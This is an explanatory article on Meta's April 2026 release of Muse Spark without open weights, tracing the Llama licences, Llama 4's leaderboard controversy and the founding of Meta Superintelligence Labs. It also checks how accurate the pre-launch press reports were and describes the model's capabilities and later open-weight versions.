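# Meta's release of Muse Spark without open weights in April 2026

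## What are open weights, and what had Meta released before Muse Spark?

Muse Spark is an artificial intelligence model that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released on April 8, 2026. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta had set up the previous summer. Meta did not publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that others would need to run it. Meta had let outsiders download its earlier main models, the Llama family, and run them on their own computers. It later partly reversed the decision, releasing a smaller downloadable model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 and publishing the weights of a later version of Muse Spark on October 15.

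### What a holder of weights can do

A language model takes a stretch of text, calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the process. The calculation uses billions of stored numbers, called weights. These start as random values, and during training, software compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve them. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a second stage, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. The finished weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and a suitable computer can run the model.

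A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the files and closed if the developer keeps them private. Other people use a closed model through the developer's apps or through an API, which carries requests from their software to the developer's computers and returns the answers.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge summaries from doctors' notes. If it uses an API, every patient's notes go to the developer's computers, and the hospital has to rely on a contract to govern how they are handled there. If it downloads the weights, it can run the model on its own server. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless the user publishes them or sends them to Meta. If the hospital instead buys a finished product from a vendor, it has to ask the vendor what happens to the notes.

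The server does not have to be enormous. Llama 4 Scout, a model Meta released in 2025, has 109 billion weights. Stored at 16 bits each, they would fill about 218 gigabytes. Engineers can round them to 4 bits each, which loses some accuracy but reduces the total to about 55 gigabytes. That fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

The hospital can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a few thousand of its own past summaries so that it learns the hospital's style and abbreviations. Some closed developers sell a limited form of fine-tuning through their APIs, but they keep the altered weights. A university laboratory would care more about inspecting the model. Researchers who have the weights can record the intermediate numbers as the model runs, change some of them and see how the answer changes. An API customer normally sees only the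 model's text output.

Another advantage of open weights is that the hospital's saved copy doesn't change. A closed developer can alter or retire the model behind its API, and the hospital would then have to test its summaries again. Meta has dropped Llama 3.1 70B from its download page, and in its FAQ it tells people who can no longer find the model to use the newer Llama 3.3 70B. A hospital that had saved the older files could keep using them.

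All this takes money and staff, so a small hospital may well prefer the API. It could also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. Meta lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and many smaller firms as hosts for Llama. The notes would still leave the hospital, but it could change hosts without changing models.

### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Meta has called Llama "open source" in most of its announcements. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term, disagrees. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, a response to Llama 2, it pointed out that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups or restrict fields of use, and that Llama's licence does both.

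Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) discriminates by company size. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The Llama 2 licence and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) set the same threshold. When the clause first appeared, Fortune (2023) read it as a move to lock out rivals, at odds with the altruistic tone of the launch. The test applies once per version, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights to a model it already has.

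Llama's restriction on use is in a separate policy that every licensee must accept. The policy prohibits operating critical infrastructure, among other uses. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid. The Open Source Initiative objects that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out to be valuable. It cites the Linux kernel, which ended up in medical devices and aircraft because no licence prevented it.

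Later versions of the licence added a further limit. For its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, Meta withholds the licence from companies and individuals based in the EU, though EU residents may still use products that non-EU companies build on them. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so a hospital in Lyon could not take up the Llama 4 licence itself, but it could buy an American product built on Llama 4. The Open Source Initiative somewhat overstated the limit in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, where it complained that Meta now excluded everyone in the EU from using the model.

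The licence also weakens the permanence described above. Meta may end the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence on the day they file.

Strict open source would also require more than the weights. The European Open Source AI Index (2025), which grades models on how much their makers disclose, lists no peer-reviewed paper for Llama 4 and no datasheet (a document describing the training data). The Open Source Initiative is right that Llama is not open source, and Meta comes close to conceding this in its FAQ, where it answers "Are Llama models open source?" with neither yes nor no and describes a "bespoke commercial license". The restrictions have little practical effect on most users outside the EU, who have far fewer than 700 million customers and do not run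 power grids. These users get the weights free of charge and may modify them, sell products built on them and pass them on, so "open-weight" is an accurate description.

### From LLaMA to Llama 3

Meta restricted access to its first release. On February 24, 2023, it announced LLaMA (later spelled Llama) in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, which are roughly the same as weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence covered only non-commercial research, and Meta would approve applicants case by case. Meta wanted to share the models because restricted access was keeping researchers from understanding how such systems work, but it limited the sharing to prevent misuse.

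The limit held for about a week, until a member of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files and copies spread across the internet. In *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Vice called it the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, but it defended its release strategy and asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a copy. In *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, CyberScoop quoted Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position because the general public still had little access to the model, while any malicious actor who wanted it could get it.

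In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about LLaMA on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They granted that open access helps outsiders find flaws and keeps a few companies from dominating the field. But they worried that weights on the open internet stay available to everyone, whereas the developer of a centralised model can update it when people abuse it. They wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note posing as someone's son who needs money, while LLaMA would produce it. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API instead.

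Six weeks later, on July 18, 2023, Meta instead released Llama 2 with weights that anyone who met the licence terms could download for research or commercial use. In the announcement, Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, a measure of demand rather than use. It also argued that releasing the model openly was safer because many outside developers would test it and find its faults quickly.

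Llama 3 followed on April 18, 2024, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens (the word pieces that models read), seven times as many as Llama 2. Meta (2024) said it had set out to build open models on a par with the best proprietary ones. The largest version of Llama 3, still in training that April, came out on July 23 as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had barred users of Llama 2 and 3 from training other AI models on Llama's answers, a practice called distillation. From Llama 3.1 onward, it allowed this, provided that the new model's name began with "Llama".

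### Zuckerberg's case for openness

On the day of that release, Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Much of it described the benefits to developers, which are similar to those in the hospital example: control over their own model, privacy for their data and lower running costs. He also explained why he thought giving models away was good for Meta, which is the part of the letter most relevant to what came later.

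Meta's apps run on phones whose operating systems belong to other companies, and Zuckerberg complained that Apple's fees and rules had kept Meta from building what it wanted. He argued that if a few closed providers owned the best AI models, a competitor would again decide what Meta's products could do, so Meta needed access to a leading model that no rival could withdraw.

That explains why Meta would build its own model, but not why it would publish the weights. Meta published them so that people outside the company would help improve the model. If thousands of companies built on Llama, they would write tools for it and find cheaper ways to run it, chip makers would tune their hardware to it, and Meta could use the results. Meta had seen this happen with its earlier free software. It often cites PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI systems, and React, a framework for web and mobile applications,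 both of which became industry standards.

Zuckerberg argued that Meta gave up very little by publishing its models. A company that depends on selling access to its models would destroy its own revenue by publishing them, but Meta did not sell access and made its money from advertising. He also expected competition to stay so close that any one model would give its owner only a brief lead, so publishing it would give rivals little they could not soon build themselves.

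The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported a simpler explanation from doubters in the week of the letter, that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a free product. This fits Zuckerberg's reasoning, because a company that is behind has less of a lead to give away and more to fear from depending on a competitor that is ahead. The 700-million-user clause fits too, since it withheld the free licence from the few companies large enough to use it against Meta.

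The argument was based on Meta's interests, so it held only while outsiders wanted to build on Llama and Meta earned its money elsewhere. For outsiders to want to build on it, Llama had to stay competitive from one generation to the next, as Zuckerberg acknowledged in the letter.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, around the launch of Llama 3, Zuckerberg said he had not committed Meta to releasing everything it made. Meta would hold back a model if it became capable of something qualitatively new and Meta judged its release irresponsible. He also mentioned a commercial exception. Meta publishes infrastructure but not Instagram's code, he said, and if the model itself became the product, giving it away would be harder to justify economically. He did not think Meta had reached that point.

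### Llama 4 and its reception

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) offered two models for download, Scout and the larger Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, and Meta had already trained the smaller models partly on its outputs. The company claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a broad range of tests. Its evidence included a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

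That score put Llama 4 in second place on the site, but it belonged to a different model from the one people could download. Meta had disclosed this by calling the tested model an "experimental chat version", but had not explained what was experimental about it. LMArena's operators then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Its answers tended to be longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. The downloadable Maverick came 32nd when LMArena tested it, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

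Because the weights were open, outsiders could run the published model themselves, notice that it behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard, and submit it to the same vote.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, found a second problem. In March 2025 alone, just before the launch, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting the image leaderboard. LMArena allowed this, and Google tested 10 variants in the same period, but the practice still distorts the ranking because every rating contains some luck. A company that tests 27 variants and publishes only the best result is likely to pick one that was lucky.

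Llama 4's 32nd place is weak evidence of its quality on its own, because the gaps between neighbouring models were small and the same table put an older Chinese model above some of Anthropic's most widely used ones. On a combined index of seven standard tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Maverick first scored 49, one point below GPT-4o and four below the latest version of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. A correction to the scoring later raised Maverick to 50 and Scout from 36 to 43. These results were respectable but not leading, and developers could also download the higher-scoring DeepSeek V3.

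Scout and Maverick's most serious failure was with long documents. Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. But when the website Fiction.live tested whether models could follow a complicated story, Scout answered 15.6 percent of the questions correctly at 120,000 tokens. Maverick answered 28.1 percent correctly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven results on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly, and denied a rumour that Meta had trained on the test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later gave a harsher account as he left the company. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher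 like me what to do*. He said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun had quarrelled with the new leadership and by his own account had little to do with the language models after the first LLaMA, so he is a more reliable source on the leadership's mood than on the testing. His remark about different models matches what LMArena found, but it does not support the rumour about test questions.

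Meta released Behemoth's smaller sibling models but never Behemoth itself. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed it because engineers were struggling to improve it. According to RTÉ's account of that report, *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, staff questioned whether the gains over earlier versions justified a release. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, wrote that an internal target of June had slipped to "fall or later". Lockwood states on a personal website that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly, which is consistent with those reports but is not confirmation from Meta.

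### The founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg responded by bringing in new leadership. On June 12, 2025, Scale AI, a San Francisco company that labels training data for AI developers, announced that Meta would invest $14.3 billion in it and hire its co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. According to Nusca (2025), in *Meta invests $14.3 billion in Scale AI, hires CEO Alexandr Wang*, the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion and reportedly gave Meta 49 percent of the company without voting rights. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) gives a rounder price of $15 billion, citing unnamed sources. Scale's customers included Google and OpenAI, which now had to consider whether to keep using a supplier that Meta nearly half owned.

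On June 30 Zuckerberg moved all of Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer, Fortune (2025) reported. The organisation included the teams that had built Llama, the product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory. In his memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg said the aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone" and announced that the organisation would also include a new lab to develop the next generation of models. That lab became TBD Lab, which built Muse Spark.

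## What was reported before the launch, and how accurate was it?

Meta said little publicly about its next model between the summer of 2025 and April 2026. Most of what outsiders learned came from journalists quoting unnamed people inside or close to the company. Those people were right that the first model would be closed and that open versions would come later, but their dates were unreliable.

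### The first reports and Zuckerberg's letter, July 2025

Within weeks of the founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a small group of its senior members, including Wang, discussed abandoning Behemoth, a very large, unreleased Llama 4 model, and developing a closed model instead. The New York Times reported this in July 2025, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, and the technology news site The Information reported something similar. Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, quoted the Times report and noted that Meta had not yet decided. Siegler suspected that insiders who wanted to keep the open strategy were leaking the talks to put pressure on the company. This guess was reasonable, and people who leak for that purpose have some reason to make a discussion sound like a decision.

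A Meta spokesperson replied, "Our position on open source AI is unchanged." The spokesperson said Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models, but that it had never released everything it developed and expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models". Siegler dismissed this as spin and argued that a closed model from the new lab would be a massive change from the strategy in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter.

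The full statement was accurate. Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that he might hold some models back. But Meta had let outsiders download its main models since Llama 2, so a developer who read only the statement's first sentence would have expected to download the next model too.

Siegler also predicted, without inside sources, that like its rivals, Meta would keep its most advanced models closed and publish older and smaller ones more selectively.

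On July 30 Zuckerberg signed *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words on Meta's new aim. He wrote that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at everything, was "now in sight" and that its benefits should reach as many people as possible. He added that it would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had written an entire letter arguing for openness.

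Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took the remark as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. Meta had not answered her questions when the article appeared. Her reading was correct, though the letter contained little evidence for it. Zuckerberg did not name a model, a date or a test for deciding what was too dangerous to publish. He also tied his caution to superintelligence, so readers could easily have assumed that he meant a distant system rather than the model Meta would release the following spring.

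### The Avocado reports of December 2025

On December 9, 2025, CNBC reported that Meta was working on a new frontier model, code-named Avocado, that might be proprietary. Many people at Meta had expected it before the end of the year, but the company was now aiming for the first quarter of 2026. According to eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta's Pivot From Open Source*, CNBC's sources said the model was still going through training-related performance tests, which Meta hoped would ensure a good reception.

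A Meta spokesperson told CNBC that training was going to plan and that there had been "no meaningful timing changes". Outsiders could not check this because Meta had not announced a date. Both accounts may have been true, since employees could have expected a model by December without management promising one. The spokesperson addressed only the schedule and did not say whether the model would be open.

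Bloomberg published a longer account the next day. The version in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025), cited people familiar with the matter who would not speak publicly about internal plans. They expected Avocado in the spring and said that Meta might launch it as a closed model and sell access to it, as Google and OpenAI did with theirs. They also said that Wang favoured closed models. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) described the company's new focus as a model "customers pay to use".

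Some of what Bloomberg reported had already happened, which makes it better evidence than a plan that might change. After the launch of Llama 4, Meta told some employees to stop talking publicly about open source and Llama while its leaders reconsidered those efforts, according to a summary of the Bloomberg story, *Meta Said to Shift to Profit-Driven AI Model Development Using Alibaba's Qwen* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025). Bloomberg also reported that some employees had been encouraged to keep LeCun, the best-known defender of open models at Meta, out of the spotlight before he left.

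Other outlets repeated the story with small changes. Wagner and Griffin had written that Avocado "may" be closed, but The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* and the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES both described a closed launch as the expected outcome. DIGITIMES also wrote that Meta had trained Avocado with the help of OpenAI's proprietary systems, whereas Bloomberg had named gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. DIGITIMES's mistake left out the most interesting part of the story, that Meta had reportedly used a rival's open-weight model to train one it might keep closed.

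### Why the distillation report matters

According to Bloomberg's sources, TBD Lab was training Avocado partly by distilling from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. If the sources were right, Meta was using its competitors' open-weight models to build a model whose weights it might not release.

*Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview by Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, describes two ways of distilling one model, the teacher, into another, the student. The simpler way is to have the teacher answer many questions and train the student on the answers, as if people had written them. A developer can also do this with a closed model, because the method needs only the text of the answers.

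The other way takes more information from the teacher. Before a language model picks its next word, it calculates a probability for every possible word. Suppose the text so far is "The patient went home on", and the teacher gives Monday a probability of 60 percent, Tuesday 30 percent and Friday 10 percent. If the teacher then writes "Monday", the text shows the student only that word, while the probabilities also show that Tuesday was half as likely and that Friday was possible. The developer adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. The developer normally needs the teacher's weights for this, because getting the full list of probabilities requires running the teacher on the developer's own computers.

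Meta could have used either method with Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen. Training on written answers seems more likely, because the three families split text into different word pieces and their probabilities do not line up neatly with a new model's.

Distillation itself is common. Hugging Face notes that Google used a larger teacher model to train Gemma 3, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on the reasoning of its R1 model. Meta had also used its own Behemoth model as the teacher for the smaller Llama 4 models. The teachers in the Avocado report, however, belonged to companies Meta was trying to catch up with.

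Meta did not let others do this with its own models until Llama 3.1. When Llama 2's terms included the ban, Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Fortune that Meta had probably studied the competition and wanted some control over who used the model and for what. If Alibaba had attached Llama 3.1's naming condition to Qwen, Meta would have had to start its new model's name with "Qwen".

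Meta's use of Qwen drew particular attention in China. DIGITIMES explained that Alibaba had long been trying to bring Qwen level with Llama, and that Chinese companies had built their own models on Llama, sometimes controversially. Now Meta was apparently using Qwen to train Llama's successor. Chelsea_Sun argued that Alibaba would earn no significant revenue from this, but that it helped Qwen's reputation among developers.

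It was also awkward for Zuckerberg, who had warned on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that state censorship might shape Chinese models. A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its biases, including its omissions. The risk would depend on what Meta asked Qwen to do. Worked solutions to mathematics problems would carry little risk, while answers about Chinese history would carry much more.

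The report is also relevant to Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that Meta would gain from outsiders' work on Llama. A company can benefit from other companies' open models without publishing anything, because open-weight licences generally do not require it to release what it trains with them. Siegler had raised the same problem for Meta in July, when he suggested that competitors, possibly including DeepSeek, might have distilled Llama into better models.

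Only Bloomberg's unnamed sources support the claim about Avocado. The Decoder, DIGITIMES and Chelsea_Sun all repeated it from Bloomberg, so they do not confirm it independently. It remained unclear which Qwen model Meta had used. There is no public measure of how much the three teacher models contributed, and Meta had four more months to change the model before its release. This evidence does not justify calling Muse Spark a copy of Qwen. It is quite plausible that Meta's engineers used Qwen and the others somewhere in training, given how common the practice is.

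### Reports of a delay in March 2026

Zuckerberg lowered expectations in late January 2026. According to The American Bazaar, he told analysts that the first model would be "good" but that it mattered more as a sign of how fast Meta was improving. On February 4, The Information reported that Avocado did better than Meta's earlier models and some older competing ones, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny*.

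On March 12, the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed the release until at least May because Avocado trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests* says that the Times relied on three people familiar with the matter, and that Meta had planned to launch in mid-March. According to the Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*, Avocado had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5, from March 2025, but not its Gemini 3.0, from November.

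Reuters' *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (2026) cited its own source, a person familiar with the matter, who also placed the model between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and expected it in May or June. The Times' account is therefore better supported than Bloomberg's claim about distillation, although Reuters' source may have been one of the people who spoke to the Times.

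The Times also reported that the heads of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run Meta's AI products, but had not decided anything. TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features in AI products, reported in *Meta tests Avocado 9B, Avocado Mango Agent, and more* that Meta was already comparing Gemini's answers with Avocado's and sending some Meta AI assistant requests to Gemini. TestingCatalog took this as confirmation that the licensing talks were more than theoretical. If the report was right, Meta was testing Gemini, but a company might well do that before deciding whether to license it, or to see how far behind its own model was.

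Meta's spokesman Dave Arnold told the Times that the company would "steadily push the frontier" over the year as it released new models. This was close to what Zuckerberg had told the analysts.

On April 2, The Next Web (2026) still gave May or June as the release date. It also misreported the test results, saying Avocado had fallen short of both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, when the Times had reported that it beat Gemini 2.5. Anyone relying on the article would have thought Meta was about eight months further behind than the Times' sources had said.

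### The Axios report of April 6, 2026

Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop: Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026) reported that Meta was about to release the first models developed under Wang. Its unnamed sources said Meta planned to offer versions of them under an open-source licence "eventually", but that it first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the open versions would not add new safety risks. Wang had indicated that some of the largest new models would stay closed. Axios called this a hybrid strategy and warned readers not to expect a full return to Meta's earlier openness.

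The article was less encouraging than its headline. A developer who read only that Meta would "open source versions of its next AI models" might have expected to download one that week. SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026) discussed the new report alongside one from Bloomberg in December, in which sources expected Meta to move to closed models.

The two reports are consistent about Meta's plans, since a company can keep its first model closed and release an open version of it later. They are harder to reconcile on Wang's views. Bloomberg's sources had called him an advocate of closed models. According to Axios, he believed that Meta could spread access to the latest AI and give developers an open option made in the United States. Perhaps he wanted the largest models closed and smaller ones open, and each set of sources described the part they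 cared about. He may also have changed his mind over the winter, or Axios' sources may have wanted to soften the news of a closed launch two days before it happened.

Meta would not have been the only company moving to a hybrid strategy. Axios noted that Alibaba had just kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary. Alibaba's open Qwen models had reportedly helped to train Avocado.

### Checking the reports against events

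Muse Spark was closed when it launched on April 8, as CNBC and Bloomberg had said it might be. The newsletter Memorandum described it as fully proprietary, with no downloadable weights. CNBC and Bloomberg had said only that the model "may" be closed, so neither would have been wrong if Meta had published the weights. But they deserve credit for reporting the possibility four months ahead and tying it to a particular model, which Zuckerberg's letter in July had not done. The New York Times deserves more credit, because it reported in July 2025 that senior members of the lab were discussing whether to drop Behemoth and develop a closed model. Meta never released Behemoth, and the lab's first model was closed.

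The reported dates were less accurate. CNBC had given the first quarter, which ended eight days before the launch. Bloomberg's "spring" was correct but covered three months. In March, the Times and Reuters correctly reported that Meta would miss its target for that month, but they were wrong that the release would slip to May or later. Muse Spark came out less than four weeks after their reports. Peers recalled the Times report in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market* on the day of the launch.

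The early launch doesn't show that the Times was wrong about the test results. Meta may have improved the model quickly, or it may have released it before it had caught up. Axios' report offers some support for the second explanation, because its sources said Meta knew the new models might not compete with upcoming ones from OpenAI and Anthropic in every area. The report about licensing Gemini can't be counted as right or wrong, since the Times described only a discussion.

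Bloomberg's sources were premature in describing a model that Meta could sell access to. At launch, Memorandum found no public API, and only selected partners could use the model outside Meta's own platforms. Developers were still waiting in early June. Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the API several times and had no date for it. The postponements suggest that Bloomberg's sources were right about Meta's intentions, since Meta must have planned an API in order to postpone it.

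Axios' prediction of open versions came true within about six months. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta had released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, and Meta also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would publish that version's weights. On October 15, Meta published the weights of a Muse Spark model as Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranked it as the strongest American open model by a wide margin.

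Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta had launched another family of models three days before that release, and that Meta said these models could compete at the frontier. Siegler's guess from July 2025, that Meta would open older and smaller models, was therefore about as accurate as anything the insiders had said. Axios' other claim, that some of the largest models would remain proprietary, is harder to check because Meta can publish a model's weights months after launching it.

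## What did Meta release on April 8, 2026?

Meta introduced Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, in two posts, one about the product and one about the technology. The product post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), described the model as "small and fast by design" and said that the next generation was already in development. The technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), called the model the first step on a "scaling ladder". Meta wanted to prove its new training methods on a modest model before spending far more on larger ones.

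### How the model worked

Muse Spark accepted text, images and speech and replied in text. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that it could also produce images, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), which drew on an interview with a Meta executive, reported text-only output. One request could contain up to 262,000 tokens, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. This is roughly the length of two long novels, but far less than the 10 million tokens Meta had advertised for Llama 4 Scout.

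Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model. Unlike the Llama models, which began answering immediately, it could first work through a problem in steps and change its approach if the first one failed. It could also use tools and mark up pictures. In one of Meta's demonstrations, a user provides a photo of a coffee machine and grinder and asks for a web page that teaches the user to make a latte. When the user points at a step, the page draws a box around the relevant part of the machine.

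Meta used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. The model attempted many problems, and the training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. Meta also penalised long thinking, because it planned to serve billions of people and every extra token costs money. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model at first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta called "thought compression". After that, its solutions grew longer again and its results improved further.

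People could choose between an Instant mode for quick questions and a Thinking mode for harder ones. Meta also announced a third mode, Contemplating, which runs several copies of the model as parallel agents. Each agent writes a solution and revises it over a number of rounds, and the system then combines their work into one answer. Because the agents work at the same time, the user waits about as long as for a single agent, but the mode uses much more computing power in total.

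Contemplating mode was not generally available on launch day. Meta said it would arrive gradually on meta.ai. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which announces the mode's release in Meta AI, is dated June 3. Some of the most impressive scores Meta published in April came from a mode that most people could not yet use.

### The claim about training compute

Meta claimed that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", or less than a tenth of the arithmetic. It had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a lot of data. It changed the model's architecture, how the software adjusts the weights, and the selection of data.

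Meta estimated this figure from a series of small models trained with the new methods, not from the total compute used for Muse Spark. It fitted a scaling law to the small models' results, which is a formula that relates training compute to performance. Performance usually improves along a smooth curve as compute grows, so a developer can train small models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute, fit a curve to their results, and estimate how much compute any higher level of performance would take. For example, if the curve reached Maverick's level at 50 units and Maverick itself had taken 600, the new methods would be twelve times as efficient.

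The claim is therefore about Meta's methods, and it doesn't mean that Muse Spark took a tenth as much compute to train as Maverick. Muse Spark is a much better model, so Meta may have used as much compute on it or more. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and the compute needed to answer users. A curve fitted to small models can mispredict large ones, and outsiders could not repeat the comparison because Meta kept its data and methods private. Maverick was also a fairly easy model to beat, since it trailed DeepSeek V3 when it came out. Meta said its methods were also significantly more efficient than the leading base models it could compare them with, but the post gives no multiple.

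Meta measured its claimed tenfold saving in pretraining. VentureBeat and The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) both mistakenly attribute it to thought compression, which shortens the model's reasoning when it answers a question.

### What Meta published and what it kept private

Besides the two posts, Meta published *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which explains how it ran each test. Meta summarised its safety findings in the technical post, but the full report was not ready. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* said it would come later. The full report, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is more than 150 pages long and is dated April 28, almost three weeks after the launch.

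Meta did not publish Muse Spark's weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that the design and code would also stay private. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta did not disclose the number of parameters, the training data or the training methods. For Llama 4, Meta had published both the weights and the model sizes.

Without a parameter count, nobody outside Meta could check whether the model was "small". Meta gave a size only for a later version, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). That version has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. It is more than seven times as large as Llama 4 Scout but less than half the size of Behemoth. The April model may have been a different size. Meta had made at least one other change by October, as the later version accepts a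 million tokens at once. If the sizes were similar, Meta must have meant "small" compared with the models it was planning.

### Where people could use it

On launch day, Muse Spark began powering the Meta AI app and the meta.ai website. It was free, though Axios noted that Meta might limit how much each person could use it. Instant and Thinking modes were to be available wherever the app and website already worked. Newer features, such as a shopping mode that draws on posts from Instagram and Threads, started in the United States. Among outside developers, only selected partners got API access, through a private preview.

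Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* described the app and website as "lightly used". Meta had a far larger audience on WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, whose chatbots still ran on Llama models. Meta said Muse Spark would reach those apps and its smart glasses "in the coming weeks".

On May 12, almost five weeks after the launch, Meta updated its product post to say that Muse Spark was starting to appear more widely in the four apps and in Threads, in places such as search bars and group chats. The model was due to reach Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the US and Canada over the following few weeks, and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a screen in the lens, during the summer. Meta wrote that the model was "reaching billions of people", but this describes the size of the apps, and the post doesn't include the number of people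 who had used the model. In late June, *Meta ships first smart glasses powered by its Superintelligence Labs' Muse Spark* (Dotson, 2026) reported on the first glasses to ship with the model.

### Was it a frontier model?

The Decoder called Muse Spark Meta's first frontier model. A Meta executive told Axios that it did not set a new state of the art but could compete with the latest models at certain tasks.

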